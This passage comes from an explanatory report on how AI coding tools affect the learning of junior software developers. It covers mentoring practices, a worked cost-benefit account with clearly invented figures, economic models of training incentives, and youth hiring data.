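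An attempt takes time, and a complete beginner may learn little from being stuck. A limit of perhaps 20 or 30 minutes is reasonable, though no experiment has established the best length. The attempt should produce something specific, such as a failing test or a guess about the cause of a bug. If the file goes from empty to a finished solution, the junior made no real attempt. If juniors regularly reach the limit without a guess, the tasks are too hard for them or they need a person's help sooner.

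When the junior uses the tool, they ask it to explain its code, and then they explain the code to a colleague in their own words. The six groups in the Trio experiment offer some support for asking for explanations, though the people who got them took about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Explaining the code to a colleague matters because the tool's explanation is as easy to skim as the code. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), four engineers used an agent to write a script for processing spreadsheets. Their attention faded as the agent worked, and afterwards none could say how many functions the script had. Four people cannot show how common this is, but one had more than ten years' experience, so it is not only a beginner's habit.

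Good questions include what would happen if a particular line changed and why the junior rejected another approach. If the junior repeats the tool's wording or has to ask the tool first, the explanation has not shown that they understand the code.

A senior developer then reviews the code before release. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, Adrian Harwood of the University of Manchester says that juniors in his department never work on a project alone and that seniors review their AI-assisted code. This is one manager's practice, not a measured effect. A reviewer who knows the business could catch mistakes like the rolled-back business rule. Security flaws need separate checks because experience gave little protection against them in the experiments on security interfaces.

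Review probably takes the most effort of any step. One Summer of Code mentor estimated that reviews took 20–30% longer when contributors disclosed AI use, because he ran extra tests, and one organisation left the programme because it could not handle the demands AI created. A senior engineer in Feng and colleagues' study warned that reviewers faced with "tons of code" get tired and let mistakes through. It helps to limit the size of each pull request and have the junior write down the prompts that led to important decisions. Warning signs include a growing queue, large changes approved without a comment, and seniors who quietly rewrite the code instead of asking about it.

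Finally, the junior works without AI at regular intervals, perhaps for an hour every two months, starting with a test before the new rules take effect. They might repair a planted bug in code they recently submitted, then write a small feature of a kind they have built before. The best reason for these tests is that the pupils studied by Bastani and colleagues misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Some Summer of Code organisations have similarly begun watching applicants write code over a shared screen. If the junior also reviews some AI code with known faults, the same session gives an estimate of their over-reliance rate.

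The test takes only an hour, but a single result is easy to misread. A junior who can solve 60% of such problems will score between four and eight out of ten on about 90% of tests, so a fall from seven to five is little evidence of lost skill. Several tests together, or the same kind of mistake recurring, are better evidence. If output keeps rising over those tests while unaided scores stay flat, more of the junior's tasks should count as learning. Juniors also need to know that the result will affect their training and not their pay. Otherwise they will have a reason to practise for the test and hide how they work the rest of the time.

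## Adding up the gains and the costs

Keeping AI away from some of a junior's work gives up output now in the hope of more skill later. A manager who has to choose between the two can set them out in one account:

net value = extra output now − extra review and repair ± discounted value of the change in later skill

Extra output is the value of the junior's additional work to the firm, not the number of pull requests. Review and repair covers the extra hours colleagues spend checking and fixing the work, plus the damage from faults they miss.

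The change in later skill is the gap between what the junior can do after a period with the AI tool and what they could have done after the same period without it, multiplied by what that gap is worth each year. It can be a gain, as it seems to have been for the call-centre workers. Its value depends on the job the junior will have. Most developers will still have AI in that job, so a lower score on an unaided test does not directly measure lost money. Discounting means counting later money for less, so at 5% a year, $100 due in a year counts as about $95 today.

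### Two years of one junior's work

The figures in this example are invented, although the 20% gain is close to what studies inside companies have found. A junior programmer's unaided work is worth $100,000 a year to the firm. The junior uses a coding agent for two years, and the gap in skill lasts for three years after that.

| Term | Invented assumption | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output | 20% more work for two years | +$37,200 |
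| Review and repair | Two more hours a week of a senior's time at $80 an hour, 50 weeks a year | −$14,900 |
| Later skill | Work worth $6,000 a year less for the next three years | −$14,800 |
| Net value | | +$7,500 |

The net value turns negative if the output gain is below 16%, if the extra review takes a little over three hours a week, if the lost skill costs more than about $9,000 a year, or if the gap in skill lasts five years instead of three. The discount rate has little effect. The net value is $8,500 at a 10% rate and $6,000 with no discounting.

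How long the gap lasts is the hardest of these to estimate. A firm can measure output and review hours within months, but nobody yet knows whether such a gap closes quickly or lasts for most of a career. In this example, the tool is worth $22,300 if the gap closes at once but loses $19,700 if it lasts ten years.

The same account can also estimate the cost of protecting some of the junior's practice. Suppose the team keeps AI out of ten hours of a forty-hour week, which cuts the extra output and the extra review by a quarter. This restriction costs $5,600 over the two years, and it pays for itself if it prevents at least 38% of the skill loss. If it prevents half, the net value rises from $7,500 to $9,300.

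### Whether faster work teaches more in total

Goedecke argues that doing more tasks can make up for learning less from each one. He imagines a developer who learns 75% as much per task with AI as without it. That developer must complete 1.33 times as many tasks to learn the same amount overall, so each task must take 25% less time. In general, the share of time saved must match the share of learning lost to break even. Goedecke says he does not know whether developers save that much time in practice, and he suspects that nothing really replaces working through a codebase by hand.

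The speed gains in some of the trials were large enough to make up for learning less from each task. Developers in the three-company study completed 26% more tasks with AI, so they would learn at least as much overall if r, the amount learned per task with AI as a fraction of the amount learned without it, was at least 0.79. With the 126% gain on Peng's set task, r could be as low as 0.44. The experienced developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI, so to learn as much overall, they would have needed to learn more from each task than they did without it.

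Speed and learning need to be measured in the same experiment, though, because a task that AI finishes very quickly may also teach very little. Dividing the AI group's quiz score by the other group's gives a rough upper limit for r. The true figure is lower if people could have answered some of the questions before they started. In the Trio experiment that limit is about 0.77, and AI did not clearly save time, so total learning probably fell.

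The result is better for the Sydney students. Two days later, those who had used ChatGPT remembered 75% as much as the others, but they had worked 1.47 times as fast. Multiplying the two gives 1.10, slightly above the break-even point of 1. But the result drops below 1 if both groups could have answered just 12% of the questions beforehand, which seems likely because some of the questions were about general programming ideas.

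The formula also assumes that learning adds up across tasks, and often it won't. Building a tenth web form teaches less than building the first. AI may also remove one kind of learning entirely and leave the rest. Suppose a task teaches syntax, the use of a library, program structure and debugging in equal parts, and AI removes only the debugging. Then r is 0.75, but a hundred such tasks would still teach no debugging. Goedecke's own claim is more modest. He expects the faster engineer to know more parts of a system, perhaps less deeply.

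AI can also raise r above 1. In a large preregistered experiment, Lira and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise writing with or without AI. Those who practised with it put in less effort but improved more on a writing test a day later. In a second experiment, people who practised with AI again did better than those who practised alone, but no better than those who only read an AI-written cover letter they could not edit. People seem to have learned from seeing a good example. A novice programmer might learn from a well-written function in the same way, if they read it.

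Finally, the saved time has to go into work that teaches something. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases by hand. A developer who did that, and was 26% more productive for the rest of the week, would finish only about 1% more work than before AI (0.8 × 1.26 = 1.01).

### Who gains and who pays

Goedecke also points out that employers pay software engineers to ship code, not to learn. If the junior in the example leaves after two years, the firm is $22,300 better off and the skill loss of $14,800 falls on someone else. The junior bears it if the next employer notices the gap and pays less; otherwise the next employer does. Senior developers do the extra checking, and if they do it unpaid in the evenings, the cost falls on them and never appears in the firm's accounts.

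Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1962, when Gary Becker argued that competitive firms will not pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) explains that a trained worker can leave for any employer willing to pay what they are now worth, so the trainee has to pay for the training by accepting lower wages at first. If a junior programmer accepts lower wages in exchange for training and then learns less because of AI, they get less for the pay they gave up.

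Firms could afford to train juniors because juniors did useful routine work as they learned. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI does that work almost for free, juniors can no longer pay for their training by doing it.

A manager may also care about a shorter period than the junior does. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models someone who decides how much of a worker's job to hand to AI, knowing that this reduces the worker's skill. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a manager who expects to stay three years hands over 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at about 75% of its potential under the manager's choice and 86% under the worker's own. The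 "trap" is the case where the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if the firm had never adopted AI. In the model, workers who choose for themselves and value only their output avoid the trap, because they foresee the loss and can decline the tool. Real novices are poor judges of how much they are learning, so they may not avoid it.

In the model, a team can also split into two groups. When a tool works nearly as well for a novice as for an expert, workers with little skill use it heavily, which leaves them with less skill and more reason to use it. In one example, workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill end with none, while those who start with more reach their full potential.

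This follows from how Caosun and Aral define learning. In their equation, workers learn nothing from work they hand to AI, which in Goedecke's terms sets r to zero. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly assumes that AI help and effort are perfect substitutes, so more help always lowers skill. The call-centre workers and the children who learned Python with Codex are hard to fit into either model. The models are useful for working out what managers would do if AI replaced practice, but they are not evidence that it does.

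### When training juniors still pays

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask when a firm would still want to train someone. In their model, juniors have no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so they work in exchange for it. AI takes over the simplest tasks, so juniors must reach a higher level before they are useful. It may also make fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and makes a well-trained junior more valuable.

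The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number, e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, there is no such guarantee. The senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path altogether.

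For example, suppose AI alone does work worth $50,000 a year and a fully trained developer using AI produces $150,000. The ratio is 3, so training is safe. If a better model then raises the first figure to $80,000 and the second to $200,000, both produce more, but the ratio falls to 2.5. These numbers are invented. To get real ones, a company would need to track what highly trained people produce with AI and what AI produces on its own, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Few software teams could put a reliable value on either.

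Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, focuses more on whom novices learn from. In his model, novices work next to an expert, pick up skills that are hard to write down, and later become as good as that expert. Suppose the best developer in a city needs four juniors, and an AI tool reduces that to three. The fourth finds a job with a weaker mentor, learns less, and passes on less to juniors of their own. Output rises straight away because machines do more of the routine work, but good practice can spread more slowly in the next generation even if every junior still has a job.

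But if the tool saves the best developers enough supervision time, they can take on more projects and end up with more juniors than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but he acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. In the model, automating tasks that involve no contact with an expert doesn't harm learning either, which supports letting an agent rename a field in forty files. Where a tool does weaken training, he suggests limiting or taxing some uses, or subsidizing junior jobs with good mentors.

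Competition for staff might give firms their own reason to protect learning. Singh and colleagues model firms that cannot outbid one another on pay but can offer jobs that build more skill. If workers care enough about building skill, a firm may keep them more involved in the work than its own needs would justify. In the model, the benefit goes mainly to workers who are already fairly skilled, because extra skill raises their market value most. A firm whose workers never leave instead involves its weakest workers most, since they have the most to learn and it may need them when the AI fails. No experiment has tested either prediction on software teams.

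### Whether the lost skill will matter

All of these accounts depend on how much unaided programming skill will be worth, which people disagree about. The main reason to expect it to stay valuable is that somebody has to supervise the AI. Singh and colleagues report that AI generates about three quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. An engineer has to step in when the code is wrong or a request is unlike anything the model has seen. That takes debugging, which the Trio experiment suggests people learn less well with AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* adds that today's experts direct these tools well partly because they spent years training their judgement, so their success does not show that people who skip those years will manage as well.

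People have worried about losing skills to new tools before, and the skills sometimes survived or stopped mattering. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But a calculator is almost never wrong and does only one step of a problem. A coding agent can choose the method, carry it out and check the answer, which leaves much less for the learner to practise.

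Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that schools may be putting effort into the wrong skills. The paper suggests that the skills AI helps most to teach, such as routine programming, are also the ones it is most likely to replace at work. In a pilot survey, 20 educators rated how much AI would help in teaching various skills. Across 90 skills, their ratings were moderately correlated (0.377) with a language model's scores for how easily AI could replace each one. This result compares educators' expectations with a model's forecast, so it does not show that any skill has lost value. Peterson also describes a trap in which schools train students to a middling level that AI can match, when students would be better off with either a basic understanding or advanced expertise.

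Better agents could well make some skills obsolete. In Caosun and Aral's model, when AI alone produces more than the worker ever could, handing over the whole job is worthwhile even though the worker's skill falls to zero. Singh and colleagues distinguish capability, meaning how good the AI's work is when it functions, from reliability, or how often it functions. A more capable agent writes better code but may fail just as often, so people still need to be able to take over. Only greater reliability reduces that need. Even then, the value of human skill depends on how much damage each failure does. If failures become ten times rarer but ten times more damaging, a person who can fix them is worth as much as before.

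Remembering the exact syntax of a library is probably losing value already, because any current model can supply it. Knowing how to work out why a system behaves unexpectedly seems likely to stay valuable for longer, since developers also need that skill to judge an agent's work. A manager weighing lost skills against productivity gains should therefore give little weight to forgotten syntax and much more to weaker debugging. But novices have usually learned to debug by writing ordinary code and getting it wrong, so a task can still be useful practice even when developers no longer need to do it themselves.

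### What the hiring figures measure

If AI does junior work cheaply, firms may hire fewer juniors. The strongest sign of this comes from payroll records covering millions of US workers, analysed in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

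The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, says other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the US and the UK.

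Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for employees aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*, but the researchers could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of trade tensions, population changes and the aftermath of the pandemic. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, analysed a survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but this forecast does not cover young people specifically. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*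 (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that it is too early to determine the total effect on jobs.

These figures count jobs, so they don't measure skill loss. Skills could improve at a firm that hires half as many juniors but trains each of them better, or decline at one that hires as many as ever but lets them delegate everything to AI. Hiring still matters, because someone who never gets a first job misses all the practice it would have given them, with or without AI. Researchers would have to test the juniors who are hired to find out what happens to their skills, and would also have to record whom each one works with to check Ide's prediction.
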